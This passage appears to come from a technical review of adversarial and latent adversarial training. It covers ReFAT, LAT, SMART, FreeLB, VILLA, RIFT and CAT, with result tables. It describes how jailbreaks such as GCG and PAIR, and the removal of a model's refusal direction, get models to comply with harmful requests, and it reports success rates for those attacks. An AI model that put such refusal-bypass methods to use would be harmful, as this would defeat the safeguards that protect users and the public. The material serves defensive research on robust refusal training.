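During training, the method removes the direction at every layer for some of the harmful requests, and the model must still refuse them. The other harmful requests and all harmless ones are processed without the removal. Because the weights keep changing, the method recomputes the direction every four steps from 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests. The finished model runs without any removal.

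Training against removal of the refusal direction should protect against text attacks because successful jailbreaks seem to suppress that direction. Yu and colleagues found that four kinds of attack on three models moved activations roughly opposite to $r$. When they reset the component along $\hat r$ to its usual value for harmful requests, most of the attacks stopped working. Their evidence that removal approximates the worst perturbation is weaker. They compared the refusal direction with 99 random directions. In 4,096 dimensions, the best of 99 random vectors typically has only about 4% of its length along the gradient, so a direction could beat all of them and still be far from the worst.

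The table gives their results for Llama-3-8B, a 2024 model. The attack columns show success rates in percent. In PAIR, a second language model keeps rewriting the request until the target model complies.

| Training | MMLU | GCG | PAIR | Direction removed | Forward/backward passes per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.9 | 27.1 | 29.9 | 53.3 | – |
| Refusal examples only | 65.0 | 28.3 | 29.1 | 50.8 | 1/1 |
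| Embedding-space | 65.0 | 11.8 | 16.1 | 36.5 | 11/11 |
| LAT | 63.8 | 9.1 | 20.7 | 45.0 | 11/11 |
| ReFAT | 65.2 | 13.3 | 11.5 | 10.4 | 1.5/1 |

ReFAT takes about a ninth of the passes of the two gradient-based methods and does best against PAIR, while LAT does best against GCG. ReFAT's low figure for direction removal is less impressive because it was trained on that perturbation. The comparison with LAT isn't controlled, because Yu and colleagues tested a model that Sheshadri and colleagues had released instead of training their own.

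Some GCG suffixes still broke the ReFAT model by making it answer in Italian or in slang. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the harmless requests used to compute the direction, which were linguistically very different, and suggest using a more varied set.

### How LAT changes the refusal direction

In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) found that LAT concentrates refusal in fewer directions. They had expected it to spread refusal over many, so that removing one would do less damage. They compared the original Llama-2-7B chat model with two fine-tuned versions, one trained with perturbed embeddings and one with untargeted LAT at layer 4. For 100 pairs of harmful and harmless requests, they took the difference in activations and applied singular value decomposition, which finds the perpendicular directions that account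 for most of the variation.

LAT concentrated refusal in two directions, the first accounting for 54% of the variance and the second for 20%. In the original model, the first two directions accounted for 49% and about 5%, and in the embedding-trained model, 44% and about 5%.

This made the LAT model easier to attack with its own refusal direction. After removal of that direction, it refused 16.9% of 520 harmful requests, compared with 20.4% for the original model and 38.1% for the embedding-trained model. The 95% confidence intervals for the LAT and original models overlap, so LAT may not have made the model worse, but it was clearly worse than embedding-space training. The LAT model's direction was also the most effective against all three models. LAT did improve robustness against a direction taken from the original model, so a test using only that direction would miss the weakness.

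In Yu and colleagues' results for Llama-3-8B, direction removal also succeeded more often against LAT than against embedding-space training. But embedding-space training doesn't reliably protect against it. On Gemma-7B, removal succeeded 64.4% of the time after embedding-space training, compared with 44.2% after ordinary refusal training. Removing a direction requires access to the activations, so this weakness matters most for models with downloadable weights. It could also matter for text attacks, if they work by suppressing the same direction.

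### Cheaper LAT for text classifiers

He and colleagues cut the cost of both loops. For the outer loop, they freeze the model and train a small correction at one layer, at or above the perturbed one:

$$\Phi(h)=h+R^\top(Wh+b-Rh).$$

The rows of $R$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span a small subspace. The correction replaces the part of $h$ inside that subspace with a learned value and leaves the rest unchanged. With 64 rows in a model 4,096 coordinates wide, $R$, $W$ and $b$ have about 524,000 parameters, or 0.0066% of an 8-billion-parameter model. Fewer rows gave weaker protection. On Llama-3.1-8B, GCG attacks succeeded 94% of the time with 4 rows, 56% with 32 and 15% with 64.

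The correction's effectiveness also depends on which tokens and layer it is applied to. The classifiers read their label from the last token, but correcting only that token in Pythia-1.4B left GCG with a 61% success rate, because attention carried the perturbation over from neighbouring tokens. Correcting the last 20 tokens reduced the rate to 26%. A correction in a very late layer was much less effective than one in an early or middle layer.

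One method computes the inner-loop perturbation on a pruned copy of the model, then applies it to the full model. It scores each neuron in the feed-forward blocks, which hold about two-thirds of a transformer's parameters, by multiplying the neuron's activation by the gradient of the loss with respect to that activation and summing the absolute values over a small set of clean examples. The copy omits the lowest-scoring quarter of these neurons. On Pythia-1.4B, this cut computation by about 20% and raised the success rate of the GCG attack from 26% to 33%. The success rate rose to 95% when a random quarter was dropped instead, and to 89% when the lowest-scoring half was dropped. The retained neurons were mostly in early and middle layers.

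The next table compares the combined method with full LAT on film reviews.

| Model | GCG success, full LAT | GCG success, cheaper method | Computation saved per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2% | 15% | 16% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 10% | 26% | 41% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 14% | 33% | 31% |

The average saving is 29.6%, but the largest model saves the least. Memory may be the better reason to use the method, since peak use fell by 57% to 74%. Robustness varied with the task. With Pythia-1.4B on spam detection, the method did better than full LAT (8% attack success against 29%). On a password-matching task with very short inputs, GCG succeeded 52% of the time against the method, 88% against full LAT, and 4% against R2D2, which trains on real suffixes. The GCG attacks ran for only ten rounds on 100 examples, so a longer attack could succeed more often. He et al. haven't tested the method on chat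 models.

### Image backbones

The preference for early layers doesn't carry over to image models. Casper and colleagues perturbed a ResNet-50's activations after the last residual block, close to the output. In 2017, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues used cached gradients to perturb a VGG network, starting at the first layer and scaling the step at each layer by the range of that layer's gradients. As they extended the perturbations to deeper layers, accuracy on clean CIFAR10 images rose from 89.5% to 91.3%, compared with 89.4% without perturbation. On the much larger ImageNet, the method raised AlexNet's accuracy from 56.1% to 59.2%.

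The gain in clean accuracy came with less robustness to large attacks. At the largest radius tested, the layerwise model classified 68.4% of attacked CIFAR10 images correctly, compared with 77.1% for a model trained on attacked images and 34.7% for an undefended one. At the smallest radius, the layerwise model did slightly better than the model trained on attacked images, with 88.0% against 86.4%.

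Kumari, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models*, combined the two. They found that models already trained on attacked images were still easy to fool through small shifts in their hidden layers, so they fine-tuned them for a few more epochs on both kinds of perturbation. To set the radius at a layer, they measured how far real input attacks move its activations:

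$$\epsilon_l\;\propto\;\operatorname{mean}_x\,\big\|h_l(x)-h_l(x_{\text{adv}})\big\|_\infty .$$

On CIFAR10, two epochs of training with adversarial perturbations at one layer raised robust accuracy from 47.1% to 53.8% and clean accuracy from 87.3% to 87.8%. Random noise at the same layer had almost no effect. On a subset of ImageNet, robust accuracy rose from 17.5% to 22.0%, but clean accuracy fell from 91.8% to 89.9%. Robustness improved as the perturbation moved deeper, but fell in the last few layers. Perturbing one of four layers, chosen at random at each step, did nearly as well as perturbing the best single layer, with 53.5% robust and 87.3% clean accuracy.

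A more recent method, from *Robustness Feature Adapter for Efficient Adversarial Training* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2025), trains an adapter on perturbed features and can leave the backbone frozen. The adapter learns to split the features into a part that survives attack and a part that doesn't, and the finished model uses only the first part. The table shows how the choice of perturbed layer affects results for a WideResNet on CIFAR10, with a similar relative radius throughout.

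| Perturbed vectors | Seconds per batch | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image pixels | 1.187 | 94.3% | 97.6% |
| Features at layer 1 | 1.184 | 94.4% | 97.1% |
| Features at layer 2 | 0.745 | 92.6% | 71.2% |
| Features at layer 3 | 0.444 | 94.1% | 39.5% |

Accuracy under a worst-case attack can't exceed clean accuracy, since the attacker could leave the images unchanged. It can in the top two rows because the attacker there sees only the backbone and doesn't know about the adapter. The radius partly explains the steep fall with depth. In Wu and colleagues' main experiment, where layer 3 apparently has its own, larger radius, accuracy under the same kind of attack is 93.1%.

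Against an attacker who knows the whole model, an adapter on an ordinary backbone keeps only 5.3% accuracy under PGD. Standard adversarial training reaches 56.0%, with clean accuracy of 85.7% instead of 93.8%, and takes 1.862 seconds per batch. So the fourfold speed-up comes with little protection if an attacker obtains the adapter. The adapter is more useful on a backbone that is already robust. On one such backbone, accuracy under PGD stayed about the same (74.7% without the adapter, 73.7% with it), and accuracy under a different type of attack, based on optimisation, rose from 5.4% to 33.4%. But adversarially training the backbone adds to the total compute.

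### A procedure for selecting layers

These results suggest the following procedure for a transformer:

1. Train an embedding-space version first. It has no layer to tune, and LAT has to beat it to be worth the extra work.
2. Perturb the residual stream. Try single layers at about an eighth, a quarter and half of the depth, as well as a set of four spread through the model. Leave out the last few layers when testing single ones.
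3. Set the radius separately for each layer. Either measure how far real attacks move the activations there, as Kumari and colleagues did for images, or start from a fixed proportion of the activation norm. Then try values on both sides.
4. Compare the candidates on clean performance and robustness over several random seeds, and keep the attacks for the final test out of this comparison.
5. For a chat model with downloadable weights, compute the refusal direction of the finished model and test what happens without it.

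If there isn't enough compute for a sweep, perturbing four spaced layers is a sensible default for chat models. Another option is to pick randomly among several layers at each step, although the evidence for this comes from a single image dataset.

Casper and colleagues admit that LAT is sensitive to the choice of layer, less predictable than adversarial training on inputs or embeddings, and harder to configure. They add that the size of a perturbation is hard to interpret or choose in a principled way. Many published results, including those from Kumari and colleagues, and He and colleagues' figures for ordinary LAT, come from the best layer the researchers found. A developer who uses the same layer number for another model or task may therefore get much weaker results.

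## Fine-tuning classifiers and vision-language models

In 2019 and 2020, several research groups fine-tuned text classifiers and vision-language models on perturbed embeddings, mainly to improve accuracy on ordinary inputs, and they usually succeeded. Results were much more mixed when later groups attacked such classifiers by swapping actual words in the text.

Most of the work uses BERT, a text model that Google released in 2018, and RoBERTa, which has the same design but was trained on about ten times as much text. All the models these groups trained have fewer than a billion parameters, so the results are of historical interest and are not a reliable guide to current models.

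### SMART, FreeLB and ALUM

A large model can easily overfit a small set of labelled examples. Jiang, He and colleagues (2019), in *SMART*, add two terms to the task loss $L(\theta)$ to prevent this:

$$\min_\theta\; L(\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_i \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon} D\big(f(x_i+\delta_i;\theta),\,f(x_i;\theta)\big)+\frac{\mu}{n}\sum_i D\big(f(x_i;\theta),\,f(x_i;\tilde\theta)\big).$$

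The $\lambda$ term penalises any change in the prediction when the embeddings are perturbed. The $\mu$ term limits each update by penalising differences from the predictions made with $\tilde\theta$, a running average of the model's past weights. For classifiers, $D(P,Q)=\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)+\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$, a symmetric measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. If a perturbation changes the prediction from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.8, 0.2), $D$ is about 0.081, whichever label is correct.

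For each batch, SMART does the following:

1. Add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of $10^{-5}$ to every embedding coordinate.
2. Compute the gradient of $D$ with respect to the shifted embeddings and divide it by its largest coordinate.
3. Take one step of size $10^{-3}$ uphill, then clip each coordinate of the perturbation to $\pm10^{-5}$.
4. Compute the full loss with this perturbation, update the weights, and update the running average.

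The step is 100 times the radius, so most coordinates end up at the limit and the result is close to a signed step.

FreeLB, from Zhu and colleagues, keeps the true label in the loss and makes better use of the inner loop. A backward pass through the model can give the gradient for the weights at almost no extra cost when it computes the gradient for the perturbation. Ordinary PGD training throws the weight gradients away until the last step. FreeLB keeps them:

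1. Start from a small random perturbation $\delta_0$.
2. Run the model forward and backward on $X+\delta_t$. Add $1/K$ of the weight gradient to a running total.
3. Move the perturbation along its normalised gradient and project it back to the radius.
4. After $K$ rounds, update the weights once with the total.

This approximately minimises the average loss over the points that the search visits, $\frac1K\sum_{t=0}^{K-1}L(f(X+\delta_t),y)$. Zhu and colleagues used two or three rounds and a radius of 0.15 to 0.6 for the whole text. With two rounds, half of the weight gradient is computed at the random starting point, and the last perturbation does not affect the weight update.

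ALUM extends SMART's penalty to pretraining. Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Training for Large Neural Language Models*, drop the $\mu$ term and train in two stages, first with the ordinary loss and then with

$$L\big(f(x),y\big)+\alpha\max_{\delta}\,L\big(f(x+\delta),\,f(x)\big).$$

BERT is pretrained to predict hidden words. Several words may fit the same gap, so ALUM compares the model's prediction on the perturbed input with its prediction on the clean input, rather than with the original word. It uses SMART's inner loop, with the same radius and one step. Liu and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 10 for pretraining and 1 for fine-tuning.

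### Gains on ordinary text

The table compares results for RoBERTa-large on the development sets of GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks. The ALUM column shows results from adversarial pretraining followed by ordinary fine-tuning. For FreeLB, the number after ± is the spread over five random seeds. STS-B and CoLA scores are correlations times 100, and the rest are accuracies in percent.

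| Task | Training examples | RoBERTa | FreeLB | SMART | ALUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE (does one text imply another?) | 2,500 | 86.6 | 88.1 ± 1.2 | 92.0 | 87.3 |
| MRPC (paraphrases) | 3,700 | 90.9 | 91.4 ± 0.7 | 89.2 | 91.1 |
| STS-B (sentence similarity) | 7,000 | 92.4 | 92.7 ± 0.1 | 92.8 | 92.1 |
| CoLA (grammar) | 8,500 | 68.0 | 71.1 ± 0.9 | 70.6 | 68.2 |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 67,000 | 96.4 | 96.8 ± 0.2 | 96.9 | 96.6 |
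| QNLI (does a passage answer a question?) | 108,000 | 94.7 | 95.0 ± 0.2 | 95.6 | 95.1 |
| QQP (duplicate questions) | 364,000 | 92.2 | 92.6 ± 0.03 | 92.4 | 92.2 |
| MNLI (implication, larger set) | 393,000 | 90.2 | 90.6 ± 0.1 | 91.1 | 90.9 |

Most gains are below one point. Zhu and colleagues also reran ordinary RoBERTa with five seeds on five of the tasks. Compared with those runs, FreeLB gained 3.6 points on CoLA, where the baseline's spread was 1.3, and 0.5 on STS-B, where the spread was 0.2. Both gains look real. The 2.5-point gain on RTE is probably real too, although it amounts to only seven of the 277 examples in the development set. The differences on MRPC and SST-2 are small enough that a change of seeds could produce them.

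The MRPC row differs from the comparison that Jiang and colleagues published, where SMART scores highest. They list the RoBERTa and FreeLB scores as F1, which tends to be higher than accuracy on this task, but Zhu and colleagues report the same numbers as accuracy. Compared on accuracy, SMART does worse than ordinary fine-tuning on MRPC.

SMART's gains were larger on the smaller BERT-base, where scores rose from 63.5% to 71.2% on RTE, from 54.7 to 59.1 on CoLA and from 84.5% to 85.6% on MNLI, but only from 92.9% to 93.0% on SST-2. Jiang and colleagues do not report how much these scores vary across seeds. When they removed one term at a time, RTE accuracy was 70.8% without the adversarial penalty and 71.2% without the limit on updates, so either term alone gives nearly the whole gain. Either the two terms have the same effect on this task, or much of the gain comes from something else in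 the training recipe. The penalty's benefit is clearer on MNLI, where accuracy was 84.8% without it and 85.4% without the limit.

The ALUM experiments have the best control for extra computation. Liu and colleagues pretrained three BERT-base models: one for a million ordinary steps, one for 1.6 million, and one for a million steps with ALUM used in the last 500,000. The second and third took about the same time to train. After ordinary fine-tuning, the three models scored 84.5%, 85.0% and 85.8% on MNLI, and 76.5, 77.8 and 80.2 F1 on the reading test SQuAD 2.0. Longer training therefore explains about a third of the improvement. For RoBERTa, 100,000 more ordinary steps raised the MNLI score only from 90.2% to 90.3%, compared with 90.9% for ALUM.

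In a later replication, *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models*, Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned BERT on film reviews with PGD on the embeddings. Accuracy rose from 93.5% to 93.8% on IMDB, which has long reviews, and from 85.3% to 86.6% on MR, which has short ones. With a penalty like SMART's, accuracy rose to 86.5% on MR but fell to 93.2% on IMDB. When the models trained on MR were tested on Yelp business reviews, the penalty version scored 81.8%, compared with 87.1% for ordinary BERT and 88.2% for the PGD version.

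### Perturbing image regions with VILLA

*Large-Scale Adversarial Training for Vision-and-Language Representation Learning* (Gan, Chen and colleagues, 2020) applied the idea to models that answer questions about images. Its method, VILLA, mostly builds on UNITER, a transformer that takes word embeddings and one vector for each region of the image. A frozen object detector computes the region vectors. VILLA perturbs these vectors, so unlike FARE it does not change the image's pixels.

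VILLA perturbs one modality at a time. Let $v$ be the region vectors and $w$ the word embeddings. The loss is

$$L\big(f(v,w),y\big)+\sum_{(v',w')}\Big[L\big(f(v',w'),y\big)+\alpha\, D\big(f(v',w'),\,f(v,w)\big)\Big],$$

where $(v',w')$ is first $(v+\delta_{\text{img}},\,w)$ and then $(v,\,w+\delta_{\text{txt}})$. So it combines FreeLB's loss on the true label with SMART's penalty on changed predictions. The inner loop is FreeLB's with three steps, which makes training about three times as expensive. The vectors that encode positions stay unperturbed. Gan and colleagues apply the method in the last part of pretraining and again in fine-tuning.

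The table gives test scores in percent.

| Task | UNITER-base | With VILLA | UNITER-large | With VILLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA (questions about pictures) | 72.9 | 73.7 | 74.0 | 74.9 |
| VCR (answer and justify) | 58.2 | 60.6 | 62.8 | 65.7 |
| NLVR² (is a sentence true of two images?) | 77.9 | 79.3 | 80.0 | 81.5 |
| SNLI-VE (does an image support a sentence?) | 78.3 | 79.0 | 79.4 | 80.0 |
| Flickr30k (find the image for a caption) | 72.5 | 74.7 | 75.6 | 76.3 |

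These results don't include a spread over random seeds. Two of the ablations give 59.08% and 59.30% on VCR for what appears to be the same model, which gives some idea of the noise. The gains in the table are several times larger than that difference.

Adversarial fine-tuning alone raised scores by an average of 0.82 points across six tasks, adversarial pretraining alone by 0.51, and both together by 1.15. Someone with limited compute can skip adversarial pretraining and keep most of the benefit. Perturbing only the image regions or only the text worked almost as well as perturbing both (73.50% for either alone on VQA, 73.59% for both). Penalizing changed predictions mattered more. In fine-tuning, FreeLB without this penalty raised the VQA score from 72.70% to 72.82%, while VILLA, which includes it, reached 73.29%.

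### Random noise in place of an attack

R3F, which Aghajanyan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2020), in *Better Fine-Tuning by Reducing Representational Collapse*, introduced, removes the inner search from SMART. It adds random noise $z$ to the embeddings, with a standard deviation of $10^{-5}$, and trains on

$$L(\theta)+\lambda\, D\big(f(x),\,f(x+z)\big).$$

By their count, this takes a third more computation than ordinary fine-tuning, while SMART with one inner step takes twice as much.

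With RoBERTa-large, R3F and SMART both reached 91.1% on MNLI. On CoLA, R3F scored 71.2, SMART 70.6 and FreeLB 71.1. R3F's 71.2 is the best of ten seeds, though, and its median was 70.6, while FreeLB's 71.1 is a median of five. R3F therefore comes close to FreeLB on CoLA with less computation, but the published numbers don't show that it is better. Aghajanyan and colleagues also included a stronger baseline, ordinary fine-tuning run for longer with a corrected optimiser. These changes alone raised the best CoLA score from 68.0 to 69.4, nearly half of the gain usually credited to adversarial training.

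It is odd that random noise does so well here, because at this size it should have almost no effect. For a task with two classes and a small perturbation $\delta$,

$$D\approx p\,(1-p)\,(g\cdot\delta)^2,$$

where $p$ is the probability of one class and $g$ is the gradient of the log-odds with respect to the embeddings. A text of 128 tokens in RoBERTa-large has about 131,000 embedding coordinates. If the gradient's coordinates roughly follow a bell curve, a signed step of $10^{-5}$ in every coordinate changes the log-odds by about $0.0029\,\|g\|_2$. Random noise of the same size typically changes them by $0.00001\,\|g\|_2$. After squaring, the random penalty is some 80,000 times weaker, and $\lambda$ is no larger in R3F than in SMART.

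If both methods give similar gains, resistance to the perturbation is probably not the main cause. Dropout could explain the gains instead. Both methods compare two passes through the model, and if each pass drops different units, the penalty mostly measures how much the prediction depends on which units are dropped. Training would then make predictions more stable with or without a perturbation. Running R3F with the noise set to zero would test this.

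The argument doesn't apply to FreeLB, whose radius is about 40 to 170 times the length of SMART's perturbation for a text of that size. The direction does seem to matter for larger perturbations, as in Miyato and colleagues' comparison of adversarial and random perturbations.

Later work hasn't settled the comparison. *Representation Projection Invariance Mitigates Representation Collapse* (2022) uses R3F as a baseline but leaves out FreeLB and SMART based on the published results. NEFTune, which Jain and colleagues introduced in 2023, fine-tunes chat models with uniform random noise added to the embeddings, without a penalty term or second pass. The noise is scaled by $\alpha/\sqrt{nd}$ for a text of $n$ tokens with $d$ coordinates each, so its total length is about $0.58\,\alpha$ however long the text is. In the best-known NEFTune result, the share of Llama-2-7B's answers that an AI judge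 preferred to a reference model's rose from about 30% to about 65%. Because this measures a judge's preferences, it doesn't show whether adversarial noise would help a classifier more than random noise.

Longer fine-tuning and R3F are therefore sensible to try first for someone who only wants better clean accuracy. Aghajanyan and colleagues tested clean performance rather than resistance to attacks, and the attack used during training is much harder to omit when the goal is robustness, as Xhonneux and colleagues showed with a training run that left it out.

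### Word-substitution attacks

Altinisik and colleagues compared three kinds of defence for BERT on film reviews:

- Data augmentation adds altered copies of the reviews before training starts. Back-translation translates each review into another language and back, while SSMBA hides some words and lets a language model fill them in.
- Input-space training attacks the current model with real word swaps throughout training. They used three attacks for this: A2T, a variant of A2T that takes its candidate words from a language model, and BERT-Attack.
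- Embedding-space training uses PGD on the true label, or a penalty on changed predictions.

They then ran four word-substitution attacks on every model and reported the attack success rate (ASR). Some of these rates are higher than the model's clean accuracy, so they must exclude reviews that the model had already misclassified. Accuracy under attack is therefore roughly clean accuracy × (1 − ASR). The table gives this estimate using the average ASR over the four attacks.

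| Training | IMDB clean | IMDB attacked | MR clean | MR attacked | Minutes on IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.5% | 34% | 85.3% | 32% | 79 |
| SSMBA | 93.5% | 36% | 85.2% | 34% | 113 |
| Back-translation | 93.4% | 55% | 85.0% | 37% | 211 |
| A2T | 92.6% | 37% | 83.6% | 37% | 1,601 |
| A2T with a language model | 92.7% | 47% | 83.9% | 36% | 1,494 |
| BERT-Attack | 92.6% | 44% | 84.6% | 37% | 1,495 |
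| Embeddings, PGD | 93.8% | 32% | 86.6% | 34% | 158 |
| Embeddings, penalty | 93.2% | 27% | 86.5% | 33% | 163 |

Both models trained adversarially in embedding space were easier to attack than ordinary BERT on IMDB and barely harder on MR. Altinisik and colleagues conclude that input-space training is the most effective defence, but back-translation did better on IMDB and about as well on MR, in a seventh of the training time.

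Results varied widely between attacks, which the averages don't show. The A2T attack picks words by their gradient and swaps in close synonyms, the kind of change that embedding-space training resembles most. On MR, it succeeded against 33.8% of reviews with ordinary BERT and 20.9% with PGD on the embeddings, the lowest rate of any method, including training on A2T itself. But on IMDB, PGD raised the success rate of TextFooler, which finds the most important word by deleting words one at a time, from 80.6% to 94.7%.

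Altinisik and colleagues may have found little protection partly because they limited the perturbation to an $\ell_2$ length of 0.003, 50 to 200 times smaller than Zhu and colleagues' settings. They cite a 2021 benchmark by Li and colleagues in which FreeLB worked better without any limit. Their results are therefore good evidence that small-radius training gives little protection against word swaps, but weaker evidence about embedding-space training in general.

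### RIFT and the loss of pretrained features

In *How Should Pre-Trained Language Models Be Fine-Tuned Towards Adversarial Robustness?*, Dong, Lin and colleagues (2021) used much larger perturbations, designed to match synonym-substitution attacks. Their baseline replaces each word's embedding with a weighted mixture of the embeddings of the word and its synonyms, and searches for the weights that change the prediction most. Putting all the weight on one synonym is the same as swapping the word for that synonym.

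They argue that such training makes the model forget useful features from pretraining. In their runs, the weights moved steadily away from the pretrained ones, and moved further when the loss put more emphasis on robustness. RIFT, their remedy, adds a term that ties the fine-tuned model to a frozen copy of the original. For $N$ texts with the same label, let $\hat h_i$ be the fine-tuned model's feature vector for the perturbed text $i$, $t_j$ the frozen model's vector for the clean text $j$, and $s$ a learned similarity score. The extra loss is

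$$-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\log\frac{e^{s(\hat h_i,\,t_i)}}{\sum_{j=1}^N e^{s(\hat h_i,\,t_j)}} .$$

It is low when each perturbed text's vector is enough to identify the matching text among the $N$. The texts all share a label, so a model that keeps only the label can't do this.

The next table gives accuracy in percent before any attack and under two word-substitution attacks. Genetic evolves a population of altered texts, and PWWS replaces the most influential words first. The SNLI task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

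| Model and task | Training | Clean | Genetic | PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, IMDB | Ordinary | 93.1 | 38.1 ± 2.5 | 40.7 ± 1.1 |
| | Adversarial | 74.6 | 74.8 ± 0.4 | 68.3 ± 0.3 |
| | RIFT | 78.3 | 77.2 ± 0.8 | 70.1 ± 0.5 |
| RoBERTa, IMDB | Ordinary | 94.9 | 42.1 ± 2.1 | 45.6 ± 3.1 |
| | Adversarial | 80.1 | 70.3 ± 1.2 | 63.3 ± 0.7 |
| | RIFT | 84.2 | 73.5 ± 0.8 | 66.3 ± 0.7 |
| BERT, SNLI | Ordinary | 89.2 | 40.1 ± 0.7 | 19.4 ± 0.4 |
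| | Adversarial | 79.4 | 75.7 ± 0.5 | 72.9 ± 0.2 |
| | RIFT | 80.5 | 77.5 ± 0.9 | 74.3 ± 1.1 |
| RoBERTa, SNLI | Ordinary | 91.3 | 43.4 ± 1.2 | 20.4 ± 1.0 |
| | Adversarial | 87.1 | 82.6 ± 0.6 | 79.9 ± 0.7 |
| | RIFT | 87.9 | 83.5 ± 0.8 | 81.1 ± 0.4 |

The adversarial baseline provides most of the robustness but lowers clean accuracy by 4 to 19 points. RIFT improves on the baseline in every column, but only by 1 to 4 points, so the forgetting it prevents explains a small part of the drop in clean accuracy. On IMDB, BERT with RIFT is still 15 points below ordinary BERT in clean accuracy.

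BERT's baseline accuracy of 74.6% on clean IMDB reviews is doubtful, because it is lower than its 74.8% under attack and the paper elsewhere gives 78.1% for the same baseline. If 78.1% is right, RIFT barely improves BERT's clean accuracy on IMDB. The training region and the attacks also seem to draw on the same synonym lists, so the results show resistance only to an expected attack and don't establish robustness to unseen ones.

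### Why clean accuracy often rises

Adversarial training on images usually lowers clean accuracy, by as much as 10 points on CIFAR10 and 15 on ImageNet in the results that Zhu and colleagues cite. Text classifiers often gain clean accuracy instead, for several possible reasons.

SMART and ALUM move each coordinate by at most 0.00001, and Altinisik and colleagues keep the whole perturbation below 0.003. Perturbations this small rarely require the model to treat different meanings alike. Dong and colleagues perturb within a region that covers every synonym of every word, and clean accuracy falls sharply. It falls more on IMDB, where an average review allows about $6^{108}$ combinations of substitutions, than on SNLI, where a sentence allows about $6.5^4$. This fits the linear case, in which a larger radius conflicts more with the clean data. A small radius explains why adversarial training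 does no harm to clean accuracy, but not why it would improve it.

Adversarial training roughly follows the pattern expected if it works as a regulariser, helping most when there are few training examples. Compared with ordinary RoBERTa, FreeLB removed about 17% of the errors on RTE, which has 2,500 training examples, and about 4% on MNLI, which has 393,000. Varying the amount of data within one task is a better test. Jiang and colleagues added SMART to a model that learns several tasks at once, then fine-tuned it on samples of SNLI. The gain was 0.6 points with 549 examples, 0.8 with 5,493, 0.3 with 54,936 and 0.1 with all 549,367. On a smaller science dataset, the gain stayed between 0.2 and 0.4 points at every sample size. Scarce labels also can't explain why Liu and colleagues gained from adversarial pretraining on 13 gigabytes of text, because pretraining needs no labels.

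A model with smoother predictions, whose output changes little around each training example, should fit noise less closely. Gan and colleagues found the clearest sign of this when they fine-tuned LXMERT, another vision-language model, with VILLA. Its accuracy fell on the training set and rose on the validation set, as expected of a regulariser.

The results of Zhu and colleagues' 2,000-step attack fit this explanation less well. On CoLA, the PGD model was much more sensitive to perturbations than the ordinary one but still scored higher, 70.8 against 69.9. On MRPC, PGD and FreeLB both made the model smoother but lowered its score by half a point, which is only about two examples. Smoothness around the training points may help accuracy, but the CoLA result suggests that accuracy can also rise without it.

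Adversarial training can improve clean accuracy with images as well as text. VILLA raised accuracy when it perturbed only image regions, and perturbing hidden layers improved Sankaranarayanan and Chellappa's image classifiers on clean images. Liu and colleagues suggest that perturbed embeddings may stay closer to realistic inputs than perturbed pixels do, which would help a model generalise, but they leave the analysis to future work.

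## Fine-tuning chat models to refuse under perturbation

Developers of chat models usually choose a perturbation that makes a specific harmful answer more likely, then train the model to refuse anyway. A perturbation chosen only to make a refusal less likely may turn the answer into gibberish, because most possible texts are neither refusals nor harmful. The model learns little from resisting a perturbation that produces gibberish.

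The experiments so far use open models from 2023 and 2024 with 2 to 32 billion parameters, which are small and old by current standards.

### The CAT loss

Each training example consists of a harmful request $x$, a harmful answer $\hat y$ and a refusal $y$. Let $f_\theta(y|x)$ be the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to the answer $y$ after the prompt $x$. Ordinary refusal training minimises $-\log f_\theta(y|x)$. CAT (continuous adversarial training), from Xhonneux and colleagues, starts by searching for the perturbation that makes the harmful answer most likely:

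$$\delta=\arg\min_{\|\delta_i\|_2\le\epsilon}\;-\log f_\theta(\hat y\,|\,x+\delta).$$

The "toward" term is the ordinary refusal loss with this perturbation added to the prompt, $-\log f_\theta(y|x+\delta)$. Minimizing it raises the probability of one particular refusal, but the harmful answer may remain fairly likely. CAT therefore adds an "away" term, $+\log f_\theta(\hat y|x+\delta)$, which falls as the harmful answer becomes less likely. The away term isn't enough on its own, because a model could also lower it by producing gibberish.

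Both terms use only harmful requests, so a model could minimise them by refusing everything. The last term is the usual loss on ordinary conversations $(x_u,y_u)$, without a perturbation. With the published weights, the full loss is

$$L_{\text{CAT}}=-\tfrac12\log f_\theta(y|x+\delta)+\tfrac12\log f_\theta(\hat y|x+\delta)-\log f_\theta(y_u|x_u).$$

The away term has no minimum. If the model gives a harmful token the probability $p$, the derivative of $\log p$ with respect to the token's logit (its score before conversion to a probability) is $1-p$. As $p$ falls from 0.5 to 0.01, the push against the token grows from 0.5 to 0.99, which is why CAT needs cut-offs on its losses. R2D2, the method that trains on GCG suffixes, uses $-\log(1-p)$ instead, whose derivative is $p$, so the push fades as the token becomes unlikely. Xhonneux and colleagues tried this version and found no setting that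 left the model both robust and useful. But Sheshadri and colleagues got good results with it, so the problem may be in other parts of the training setup.

CAT uses the same perturbation for both adversarial terms, although that perturbation is optimized only to make $\hat y$ more likely. A separate search for the perturbation that makes the refusal least likely might strengthen the toward term, but it would roughly double the computation in the inner loop. Xhonneux and colleagues leave this second search to future work.

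### CAPO and the frozen copy

CAPO (continuous adversarial preference optimisation) builds on direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common way to train a model on pairs of answers when one is better than the other. Both methods compare the model with a frozen copy of itself from before training, whose weights are $\theta_0$. CAPO computes

$$h=\log\frac{f_\theta(y|x+\delta)}{f_{\theta_0}(y|x)}-\log\frac{f_\theta(\hat y|x+\delta)}{f_{\theta_0}(\hat y|x)}.$$

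The terms are easier to read in a different order:

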